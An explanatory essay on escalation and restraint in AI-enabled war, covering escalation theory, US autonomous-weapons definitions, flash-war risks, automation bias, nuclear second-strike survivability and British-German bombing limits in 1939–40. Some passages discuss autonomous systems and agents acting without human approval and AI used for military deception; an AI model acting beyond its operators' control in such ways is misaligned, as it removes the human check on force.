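# Escalation and restraint in wars fought with artificial intelligence

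## Escalation, restraint and the military uses of AI

Escalation in war is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a limit at least one side considers important. Restraint is choosing not to cross such a limit despite being able to. Strategists developed most of the vocabulary for both in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union needed a way to think about fighting short of all-out nuclear war. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, advise commanders and control weapons. Researchers disagree about whether AI will make wars harder to limit, and no war between major powers has yet tested their views.

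### Kinds of escalation

A war's intensity and scope can grow separately. Intensity grows when the two sides hit harder within the same bounds, with more raids, heavier bombs or a new kind of weapon. Scope grows when the fighting reaches new territory, draws in new countries or includes targets that both sides had left alone. Strategists often call greater intensity "vertical" escalation and wider scope "horizontal" escalation. An air force that goes from 100 raids a day to 120 is fighting harder, but it has escalated only if somebody regarded 100 as a limit. Whether an act is escalation therefore depends partly on how people see it, and two enemies can see the same act differently.

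Suppose that two countries, Northland and Southland, are fighting over an island, and neither has attacked the other's mainland. Northland's leaders know that Southland would regard an attack on its home ports as a grave step, but they deliberately escalate the war by bombing a port, hoping to frighten Southland into a settlement.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not expect the enemy to see it as crossing a threshold. Northland might destroy a radar on the island because it guides missiles against Northland's aircraft. If Southland's generals also rely on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack, they may take its loss as the start of one. *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), by the political scientist Barry Posen, focuses on this kind of case, in which conventional operations damage an enemy's nuclear forces or their warning systems.

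Accidental escalation starts with an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. A Northland drone goes off course, flies past the island and explodes in a Southland town, though nobody ordered an attack there. Southland's response depends heavily on whether it believes the strike was an accident. The best-known historical example is the bombing of London in August 1940 by German crews who had apparently lost their way.

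Usage varies, and some writers count accidents as "inadvertent" too. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of crisis games from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses the word for the effects of both shifting perceptions of power and very fast autonomous weapons. The narrower usage is worth keeping because accidents and misjudgments need different remedies. Better testing can make a drone less likely to stray, but it doesn't help when a weapon hits the radar its commander chose and the commander has misjudged what that radar meant to the enemy.

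### Ladders, bargains and conspicuous lines

The most familiar image of escalation is the ladder of 44 rungs that Herman Kahn, an American physicist turned nuclear strategist, laid out in *On Escalation* (1965). At rung 1, an "ostensible crisis", governments hint that a dispute could turn serious. Large conventional war comes at rung 12. At rung 44, "spasm" war, the two sides fire whatever they have left without calculation. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups separated by six thresholds, including the first clear use of nuclear weapons and the first attacks aimed at cities. A threshold is a recognised line between one level or kind of violence and the next. Strategists also call it a "firebreak", after the strips that foresters clear to stop a fire spreading. Rung 15, "barely nuclear war", covers a nuclear weapon that goes off by mistake or without authority, as well as deliberate use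 that a government passes off as a mistake.

Kahn offered the ladder as an aid to thought and did not expect a real crisis to touch every rung or to move only upwards. People who design crisis games still use it. CSIS, for example, scripted the rival country's moves to escalate from limited missile strikes to attacks on early-warning radars. But a single ladder can't show that two sides may rank the same act differently. Northland's leaders may place the destruction of the island radar near the bottom of their ladder, while Southland's generals place it near the top of theirs.

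Thomas Schelling, an economist and Kahn's contemporary, was more interested in why anyone stops partway up the ladder. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that enemies at war still share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes, and that they bargain over it through what they do and refrain from doing. A side that bombs an airfield but spares the city beside it is in effect making an offer, which the enemy can accept by sparing cities too. This can happen even when the two governments are not speaking to each other. Tacit restraint is a limit that both enemies observe without a formal agreement, usually because each fears how the other would respond.

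Such a limit depends on assurance as well as fear. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on Schelling to argue that a threat must come with a credible assurance that the adversary will escape punishment if it complies. A government that expects its cities to be destroyed whatever it does gains nothing by sparing the enemy's.

Enemies who cannot talk also need a limit that both will pick out unprompted. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Both answers are conspicuous, and each person can expect the other to notice that, though neither answer is inherently the best. Such a choice is now called a focal point. In war, it is a simple, conspicuous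 limit that adversaries can settle on without talking. The classic example is "no gas". A limit of "a little gas" would leave open how much, where and against whom, and enemies can hardly settle those details by example in the middle of a war. Rivers and national borders can also serve as limits because they are simple and conspicuous.

When one side breaches a limit, the other may respond with a reprisal, an attack it justifies by pointing to that breach. The prospect of reprisal does much to maintain tacit restraint, but carrying one out can destroy it. If Southland bombs a Northland town because the stray drone hit one of its own, Southland's leaders will think they have restored the balance. Northland's leaders, who never ordered the drone attack, may see the bombing as the first real breach and feel entitled to a reprisal.

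### Where AI enters, and where the human stands

AI has many military uses, unlike a single weapon that one side might agree not to use. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, likens it to electricity, a general-purpose technology that other capabilities draw on, and lists uses from intelligence analysis to cyber operations. Three matter most for escalation: decision support, autonomous weapons, and language models in planning. They differ in how much they leave for a person to decide.

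A decision-support system is software that analyses information or proposes targets and courses of action to people who decide. It may merge drone video with satellite images, mark a vehicle as a probable missile launcher and suggest which aircraft should strike it. The US military's Maven Smart System is one example. A person formally makes the decision by approving the strike, but how effective a check that is depends on the time available and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer who has twenty seconds for each of a hundred proposals cannot check them as carefully as one who has an afternoon for a single proposal.

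An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United States has the most detailed public definition, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so the definitions of January 2023 remain the reference point. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how advanced the technology is, and that states have agreed on no international definition.

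The directive has three categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track them, rank them, time the shot and steer itself in. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft qualifies.
- An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once someone has activated it.
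- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype of the autonomous weapon. It picks and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. A ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles while a sailor watches the screen is the usual example.

People outside the Pentagon more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, or "on the loop", who can veto one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first phrase to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. The remaining category, weapons that nobody can call back after launch, predates the present interest in AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars by itself, arguably meets the American definition.

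The boundary between the categories is less firm than the definitions suggest. An operator who selects "a particular formation of enemy tanks", rather than tanks in general, still counts as having chosen the target. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against such a formation, which scatters before they arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is doubtful that a human selected what they hit. The rules for using a weapon matter as much as its engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each attack. An enemy watching an Altius approach could not tell which rule applied, so "no autonomous weapons" is a much less conspicuous line than "no gas".

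The directive does not ban any type of fully autonomous weapon. War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, has corrected the common belief that it forbids them. The text also contains no rule against offensive ones, though Just Security reads it as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise them. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack by firing at objects, not people.

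All these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise that judgment before launch, when they decide where and for how long to release the weapon. The department has never specified what level is appropriate. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement that the vagueness was intentional, because the right level changes with the setting. Allies use other words for a similar idea. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

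Some of the directive's provisions are directly relevant to accidental escalation. The Department of Defense requires testing to show that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask the operator for more input. Its definition of failure covers enemy jamming, decoys and false signals as well as faulty code. But it asks only that the risk of striking something unintended be reduced to an "acceptable" level consistent with the mission. The tests do not cover inadvertent escalation, which begins with how an enemy interprets a strike that goes exactly as planned.

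The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out much decision-support software. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object that software that merges sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense, and that it will soon do so without a human in the loop. They would extend the definition to any such software, whether it runs inside one munition or directs many. The gap they identify is real even if their forecast proves early, because a decision-support system and a drone with no autonomy of its own can together do what an autonomous weapon does if an officer merely passes on whatever the software proposes.

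Language models, AI systems trained to produce text, are the newest of the three uses. Staff officers can ask one to summarise reports, draft courses of action, play the enemy in an exercise or look for flaws in a plan. Targeting software mostly deals with what is at a location and what could hit it. Officers can also ask a language model whether to retaliate and how hard, which brings it much closer to the choices Kahn and Schelling wrote about. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the June 2026 memorandum calls for making the most capable models broadly available to national security staff without delay, while commanders remain personally accountable.

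Usually a person reads the model's advice and decides what to do. When the model works as an agent, a program that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, the person only supervises. If a government lets the agent act without approval, the person has no role. The company Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which agents would plan, test and execute actions alongside human staff. Just Security finds it unclear where this would fall under the Pentagon's definitions.

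### Why the evidence is indirect

The ideal test of how AI affects escalation would compare many wars between well-armed states, some fought with AI and some without, but those wars have not happened. Where armies have used AI in combat, much of the record is secret, and a limit on escalation that held might have held without AI. CSIS complained that claims about AI and escalation were untested and rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games. Its own attempt at a test, in 2023, had 29 players. Late in 2025, Lonergan still listed the triggers and patterns of AI-enabled escalation as questions for future research.

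Governments are moving ahead before these questions are answered. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the United States intends to have a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems in initial operation by October 2027.

Judgments about AI and escalation have to rely on imperfect substitutes for direct evidence. Theory can explain how a danger might arise, for instance when two automated forces react to each other faster than people can intervene, but not how often it would. The history of wartime limits on bombing, gas and other methods shows how real enemies behaved when the stakes were very high, though without AI. Accidents with automated weapons and warning systems show how machines and their operators fail under pressure, but most happened outside a major war. The recent wars in Ukraine and Iran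 involve AI, but not direct fighting between two major powers. In wargames and survey experiments, researchers can vary one factor at a time, but the participants know that nobody will die. Simulations in which language models play the leaders can be repeated hundreds of times. They provide direct evidence of the models' choices, but only indirect evidence of what a government advised by such a model would do.

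## Theories of how AI could speed up or slow down escalation

Most theories about AI and escalation describe a causal chain in which an armed force adopts a system, the system changes what commanders know or how long they have to act, and that change makes a larger war more likely. A chain can be logical and still be unlikely to happen, because one of its steps is improbable. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds logical arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them. Strategic stability here means that neither of two rivals feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis.

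### Less time to decide

AI can shorten every stage of an attack, from spotting a target to assigning a weapon. If one army can complete all of them in five minutes, its enemy must respond about as quickly or lose forces before it can use them. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described this on the 80,000 Hours podcast as an arms race in speed. An army may hand decisions to software, even if it dislikes doing so, because its enemy already has.

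A nuclear-armed government that expects to lose a conventional war in hours may also plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or authorise commanders in advance to fire them. Horowitz adds that people acting in haste rely more on what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, quick intuitive judgment, and less on the slower reasoning of System 2.

Faster combat may not lead to hastier political decisions. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile while its government still has days to decide whether to widen the war. Horowitz points out that nuclear planners already allow for defeat in conventional fighting. That is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command networks. AI might even give leaders more time to think by recognising missile launches sooner. Johnson (2023) counters in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that such tools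 also speed up the war as a whole, and that subtle signals, such as a hint that one side is holding its fire, get lost as a result. Both can be right. Faster warning gives leaders more time because an enemy can do little to shorten the flight of a missile already in the air, but in a battle the enemy can use the time it saves to attack sooner.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that AI will bring war "at machine speed", joking that it is always ten years away. Commercial AI does well where data are plentiful, the same task recurs and everyone obeys the law, and these conditions are rare in war. The argument is more persuasive about running a whole campaign than about narrow tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles, for which navies have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s.

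### Flash war

In a "flash war", automated systems would react to each other so fast that the fighting would grow before anyone could stop it. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American markets fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered, as Compliance Week reported.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, draws on the regulators' report and on records of every trade in the futures market where the trouble began. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the selling at first, but they and the other middlemen never held more than 6,000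 contracts between them. Because the program's pace depended on volume, heavy trading by others made it sell faster.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the contract was close to its earlier price.

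Nobody had to behave oddly for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders kept to their usual pattern while prices fell. In an earlier version of the study, they concluded that these traders had made the price swings worse but had not triggered the crash.

A military equivalent might begin with two defensible rules. Southland's batteries fire on any drone that comes within ten kilometres, and Northland's software strikes any battery that fires on its drones. If Southland also has a rule to strike back when its batteries are hit, one drone blown off course can set off a series of attacks that no officer ordered.

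For that to happen, both sides must have let their weapons return fire over a wide area without human approval. The automatic defences that exist today mostly shoot down missiles, which cannot fire back. Horowitz expects armed forces to resist going much further, because they want reliable systems that they control. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton are less confident. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, they argue that commanders with only minutes to react may approve whatever the software proposes, in which case requiring human approval delays escalation but does not prevent it.

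After the crash, regulators made exchanges stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). War has no exchange that can halt both sides. Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose using treaties to build a similar "circuit breaker" into the weapons. Software would track the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons, and would hold back offensive systems if the total rose too fast, while surveillance continued. They concede that an aggressor might gain by staying just below the trigger. The futures price had nearly recovered within half an hour of the halt, but a pause in a flash war could not reverse the deaths in its first minutes, and the governments of those killed might want revenge.

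### How fast violence grows: an illustration

An example with invented numbers helps separate the effect of speed from the effect of hostility. Southland opens by sending 100 drones. Northland answers each attack with one 1.2 times as large, and Southland answers each of Northland's with one 1.1 times as large. So Northland sends 120, Southland 132, Northland 158 and Southland 174. Each full exchange, with one attack from each side, multiplies the size of the attacks by 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. After ten exchanges, the attacks are 1.32¹⁰, or about 16, times as large, and Southland is sending about 1,600 drones.

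| Northland's factor | Southland's factor | Growth per exchange | Size of blow after ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.32 | 16 times the first |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.045 | 1.6 times the first |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.9 times the first |

In the last row the violence slowly dies down, even though Southland still answers every blow with a bigger one. Violence grows only if the two factors multiply to more than 1, and it dies down if the product is less than 1. The product can exceed 1 without either side wanting a bigger war. If both mean to answer exactly in kind but overestimate each blow they suffer by a tenth, the violence grows by a factor of 1.21 per exchange.

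The time an exchange takes does not affect these multiples, but it determines who has time to intervene. Suppose Northland's cabinet needs twenty minutes to convene. If an exchange takes a day, the ministers can meet before the next blow, but if it takes a minute, twenty exchanges will pass before they meet. The blows would then be about 260 times as large, if either side had enough drones. Speed can also help when violence is falling. With factors of 0.9 and 1.1, violence halves after 69 exchanges, which take 69 days at the slow pace and 69 minutes at the fast one.

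A pause for human review gives people more time, but it reduces the violence only if the reviewers choose smaller replies. If Northland's officers spend an hour reviewing each reply, ten exchanges last more than ten hours instead of ten minutes, but the last blow is still 16 times as large as the first. To stop the growth, the officers would have to bring Northland's factor below about 0.91, since cutting it to 0.95 would only slow the growth.

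The calculation also assumes that Southland waits its turn. A real enemy might strike again during the hour, which gives commanders a reason not to pause unless the enemy does too. Even in the market, the right length for a pause was uncertain. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee judged that a five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after a big piece of news. The calculation also leaves out thresholds, whereas in a real war one side may stop at a conspicuous line or jump far beyond it.

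### Unclear intent

When the stray Northland drone explodes in a Southland town, Southland's leaders must work out whether an officer ordered the attack, the software failed or somebody hacked the drone. They cannot see how much autonomy the drone had. Horowitz notes that it is particularly hard to signal that an accident was an accident when software is involved. Northland may not know what caused the explosion either. Lonergan observes that even the engineers who build generative AI models struggle to explain why a model produced a particular output, and that the companies keep much about their models secret.

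Johnson cites a tendency among leaders to see an adversary as more centralised and coordinated than it is, so Southland's leaders are also likely to mistake a fault for an order. Northland may then take Southland's response for unprovoked malice. The Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* describes how such misreadings feed a spiral of action and reaction, with AI leaving less time to break it.

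An AI system may also misinterpret its own side's intentions. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and trust them to work out what that means on the spot. Scharre is unsure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. In a related exchange about nuclear warning, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that developers can train language models to be cautious and reason about the stakes.

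Still, uncertainty leads to escalation only if the injured side acts on the worst interpretation. It can also give both governments a way to back down. Johnson suggests that when a danger comes from something outside the leaders' control, it is less a test of their will, so they lose less face by stepping back. Southland might accept an explanation it does not fully believe because the alternative is war. Such explanations become harder to accept after repeated incidents, since a government that can always blame its software can also use "malfunctions" to probe an enemy's defences. Horowitz's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents is meant to make honest explanations easier to believe.

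### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A second-strike force is made up of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that it is the basis of nuclear deterrence, because a first strike is suicidal as long as the victim can still inflict unacceptable damage. States protect these weapons mainly by hiding them in submarines or on trucks that keep moving.

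AI could make nuclear launchers harder to hide by combining data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors. Horowitz describes how sensors placed in advance between Greenland, Iceland and Britain might reveal a passing submarine. A state that could track all its rival's launchers might be tempted to destroy them in a crisis, and the rival, fearing this, might fire first. Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, in their conversation with Rodriguez, also considered how an attack on the networks that carry launch orders, or much better missile defences, could create the same danger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that a lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance.

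An attacker must find nearly all of its targets at once. Horowitz points out that an attacker that has located a truck must still get the location to a weapon and the weapon to the truck, and the truck moves in the meantime. If an attacker had, for example, an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. At sea, underwater drones are short of power, communication is difficult, and an effective network would need a vast number of sensors.

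Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may thicken the fog of war. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) starts from the technique behind many early deepfakes, in which one program produces fakes, a second tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. An army could use this technique to imitate the radar or radio signature of a launcher that does not exist. Geist and Blumenthal expect the side that hides to gain more than the side that searches, because it can study its own forces in full while the searcher works from noisy and perhaps false data. They call the resulting systems "fog of war machines". *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a review of Geist's later book, lists deepfakes, false signals and radar deception among their components.

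More sensors may not solve the searcher's problem. Lin (2025) gives two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, another review of the book. First, somebody has to decide which reports to distrust, and the data cannot settle that because all of it may be unreliable. Second, as data accumulates, the work of fitting it into one consistent picture can grow faster than the available computing power. Lin notes that the second problem applies to the worst case, and that an approximate answer may be good enough in an ordinary one.

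Geist's point about countermeasures therefore matters more than the mathematics. A nuclear power is unlikely to do nothing while a rival learns to find its submarines. After radar made bombers visible, air forces responded by jamming it, dropping clouds of metal strips called chaff, and flying low. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report that Geist co-wrote, advises the US military to look for ways to use AI for deception as well as for mass.

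Better hiding would make a disarming strike less tempting but would still leave states feeling unsafe. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world", in which governments know they cannot see what their enemies are hiding and suspect that even honest attempts at openness are tricks. Decoys that protect a second-strike force can also conceal preparations for an attack.

### Automation bias and its opposite

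Automation bias could lead political leaders to act on a technical error. If software mistook a rocket test for an attack and an officer accepted the warning, it could reach the head of government as established fact. Early-warning systems are especially vulnerable to such errors because developers have no large set of real nuclear attacks to train them on and must use simulated ones. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of a missile attack to be false, but an officer who trusted the system more might have passed it on.

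A mistake by an AI system can start a war only if it makes an attack more likely and every later check also fails. Some mistakes, such as overlooking a target, have the opposite effect.

Horowitz argues that automation bias is a stage, worst when a technology is new and people expect more of it than it can do. Disappointments and accidents then produce a "trust gap", in which people rely on the technology less than its improved performance deserves. With experience, people's trust comes to match the technology's performance. Horowitz's example of the trust gap is the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Too little trust can also be dangerous, if officers ignore a good system that has correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz allows that a little distrust may be a useful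 safeguard in missile warning.

People can adjust their trust in a system only if they find out how often it is right. Officers who use targeting software every day may learn its habits, but those who run a nuclear warning system may never see it face a real attack. Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first use. In ordinary wars, programmers had repaired military software in the field, and some left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would allow no repairs. Frequent updates create a similar difficulty for AI, because officers may have learned to trust a version that is no longer in use.

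### Force without crews

A government that sends a drone does not risk a pilot being killed or captured. It may therefore order patrols and strikes it would otherwise judge too dangerous, and more of them will go wrong. Uncrewed forces could also remove a domestic check on leaders. Horowitz suggests that autocrats, who often distrust their own soldiers, could have a few loyalists run large robotic units from central command posts.

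Drones could cause more incidents without causing a bigger war. If Southland shoots down an uncrewed aircraft, Northland has no deaths to avenge and may not retaliate. In the earlier calculation, drones could increase the number of first blows but lower the factor by which Northland responds to losing a drone. But when a drone kills people on the ground, their government has as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had dropped the bomb. The argument that drones are a safer way to fight is therefore stronger for reconnaissance than for attack.

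### Threats that nobody can call back

A threat is easier to believe if the side making it cannot back out. Schelling imagined the extreme case, a "little black box" that would retaliate automatically. Johnson sets out the argument for such a device, which is that an enemy who knows exactly what will trigger it has no reason to test the other side's resolve. But an error or a false signal could trigger it too, and then nobody could stop the war.

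The Soviet Union built a system partly like it, called Perimeter. By most accounts, Perimeter would look for a nuclear attack and try to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders and send out the launch order by rocket. Horowitz notes that experts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

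Lonergan explains that autonomy and speed can make a threatened punishment look more certain, but can also undermine the threat by weakening the assurance that an adversary who backs down will be spared. Suppose Northland announces that autonomous drones will attack if Southland's fleet crosses a certain line. Southland's admiral crosses it, then reconsiders and turns back. If the drones are already on their way and Northland cannot recall them, turning back achieves nothing. Even if the admiral only suspects that Northland cannot recall them, the admiral may see no point in turning back.

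The benefit is also harder to obtain than the theory implies. Northland must convince Southland that the drones work as described, but revealing how they work would help Southland defeat them. If Northland keeps the details secret, Southland may be unsure of both the threat and the assurance.

Horowitz thinks most governments would not give up control in this way, because leaders want to keep their options open and to decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons. Britain, China, France and the United States have all said that they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* agrees that governments are unlikely to hand over the launch decision, and says the danger lies in arms races, miscalculation and machine speed, which could push people towards choosing war. Russia is a possible exception, because its planned Poseidon,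 a nuclear-armed underwater drone, would have no crew to make a judgment in a crisis, though how far the project has got is disputed.

Horowitz predicts more broadly that states sure of their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI, since they have little to gain from an unreliable system. Insecure nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted. This is plausible, but AI might also change how secure states feel. By the same reasoning, a state that now trusts its second-strike force might automate its response if AI made its forces easier to track.

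### Cause or instrument

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge questions how much of this is due to technology. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, Talmadge (2019) examined three Cold War cases and found little sign that new technology was the main cause of escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided. More often, leaders used it to carry out decisions they had made for other reasons. A new capability was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely enough to produce it. On this view, better tracking of submarines is most dangerous when the government that has it already wants to be able to win a nuclear war. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, which applies the argument to India and Pakistan, likewise treats the two sides' intentions as the driver of the cycle and their weapons as secondary.

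Others think new technology changes the decisions themselves. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the collection that includes Horowitz's article, argues that the assumptions of rationality and deterrence no longer hold.

Three cases from one period cannot settle the question, and none involved AI of the present kind. Talmadge's explanation works best where a leader has to choose, as with a first strike or a drone raid. It fits a flash war less well, since the fighting would grow before any leader had decided to escalate. Even then, someone would have decided, perhaps years earlier in peacetime, what the weapons could do without human approval.

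## How Britain and Germany came to bomb each other's cities

In September 1939 the governments of Britain and Germany both promised not to bomb civilians. A year later the German air force, the Luftwaffe, was attacking London night after night, and in February 1942 Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) received orders to make the morale of German civilians its main target. Both governments had reasons to limit strategic bombing, meaning air attack on an enemy's industry, infrastructure or cities. Historians disagree about whether the limits broke down through an accident, a deliberate choice or a series of small steps.

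### Rules that nobody ratified

Governments began to restrict air attack before aircraft could do much damage. Delegates at The Hague in 1907 banned the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means". The ban did little to protect people near military targets in the First World War. In June 1917, German aircraft aiming for London's docks and railways hit a school, killing or injuring 120 children.

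Lawyers from Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States tried again, and finished a code of air warfare at The Hague in February 1923. Gray reproduces its main articles in *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*. One banned bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civilian population". Another allowed attacks only on military targets, such as troops, depots, arms factories and the railways that armies used. Crews could not bomb such a target if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Aircraft could, however, bomb a town close to fighting on the ground if the forces there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

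No government ratified the code, and Britain, France and the Netherlands particularly opposed it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that it was too complicated to hold in wartime anyway. Most major factories, ports and railway yards were in or near cities, so a crew aiming at a lawful target could still kill many civilians. J. M. Spaight, a British official who had taken part in the talks, warned that "the cities will be bombed, whatever rule is laid down".

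In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister, suggested to the cabinet that all countries scrap their military aircraft. A ban on military aircraft would have been a much more conspicuous line, but the French government refused. In 1938, after air raids on cities in Spain and China, the League of Nations unanimously resolved that air forces must not bomb civilians intentionally, must aim only at military targets they could identify, and must take care not to hit civilians nearby. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had presented much the same principles to Parliament that June.

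In September 1938 the Air Ministry told the RAF's Bomber Command that it could at first attack only targets that were "manifestly and unmistakably military on the narrowest interpretation". Sir Cyril Newall, the head of the RAF, did not expect the restriction to last, but wrote that Britain could not be the first "to take the gloves off".

### Why Germany bombed Warsaw and spared London

When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments at war to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their enemies kept the same promise. Britain, France and Germany agreed. The Luftwaffe then bombed Warsaw heavily, and the German government argued that Warsaw was defended and that the 1907 Hague rules protected only undefended towns.

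Scharre and Lamberth suspect a more important reason was that Poland could do little to retaliate. The Polish air force managed a single raid on Germany, against a factory in Ohlau. Hitler was much more careful with Britain, which had a bomber force. He ordered his forces not to provoke an air war, and initially forbade even air attacks on British warships unless the British attacked first.

Fear of retaliation only partly explains Germany's early restraint. In a RAND Corporation study, *The Road to Total War*, Sallagar (1969) points out that the Luftwaffe could not mount a sustained attack on Britain from bases in Germany. Hitler also hoped that Britain would accept a settlement, and he regarded terror raids as a psychological weapon, best saved for an enemy close to surrender. By late June 1940 the Luftwaffe had captured airfields within easy reach of England, and British bombers had shown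 that they could do little damage. Hitler still waited more than two months before attacking London. His hope of a settlement explains that delay better than fear of the RAF does.

British leaders had mixed motives too. After the bombing of Poland, Newall telegraphed the RAF's commander in France that the promise to Roosevelt no longer bound Britain and that "expediency" now governed its actions. He listed the need to save aircraft, the danger of German retaliation and the opinion of neutral countries. Bomber Command was small and poorly equipped, so it had little to gain from exchanging raids on cities. Gray finds that government policy still stayed stricter than Newall's telegram implied, partly because Chamberlain thought Britain would benefit from having the "moral right" on its side.

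### The decision of May 1940

Germany attacked France, Belgium and the Netherlands on 10 May 1940. The same day, German aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg, apparently by mistake, and for years afterwards Nazi propaganda blamed the British for the deaths. On the night of 11 May, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) calls this the first strategic raid of the war but adds that it too may have been an accident.

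On 14 May the Luftwaffe bombed Rotterdam. About 1,000 Dutch civilians died, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. The next day the British cabinet authorised attacks on industrial targets inside Germany.

Scharre and Lamberth say the bombing of Rotterdam changed Britain's thinking. It probably did influence the cabinet, but ministers had already been debating such raids every day, and the Allied armies were in serious trouble. Sallagar attributes the decision to both the military crisis and Rotterdam. The RAF could now attack targets "as closely related as possible" to purely military ones, which could mean almost any large factory, refinery or railway yard. Sallagar calls this the last identifiable firebreak that Britain crossed, and believes ministers did not grasp how serious the step was because they expected to be able to stop whenever they chose.

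Germany did not retaliate at the time. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, wanted revenge, but Hitler dismissed the idea. According to General Walter Warlimont, a member of his staff, Hitler supposed that somebody in Britain had lost his head or that the RAF had acted without the cabinet's permission. But the cabinet had approved the raids after 15 May.

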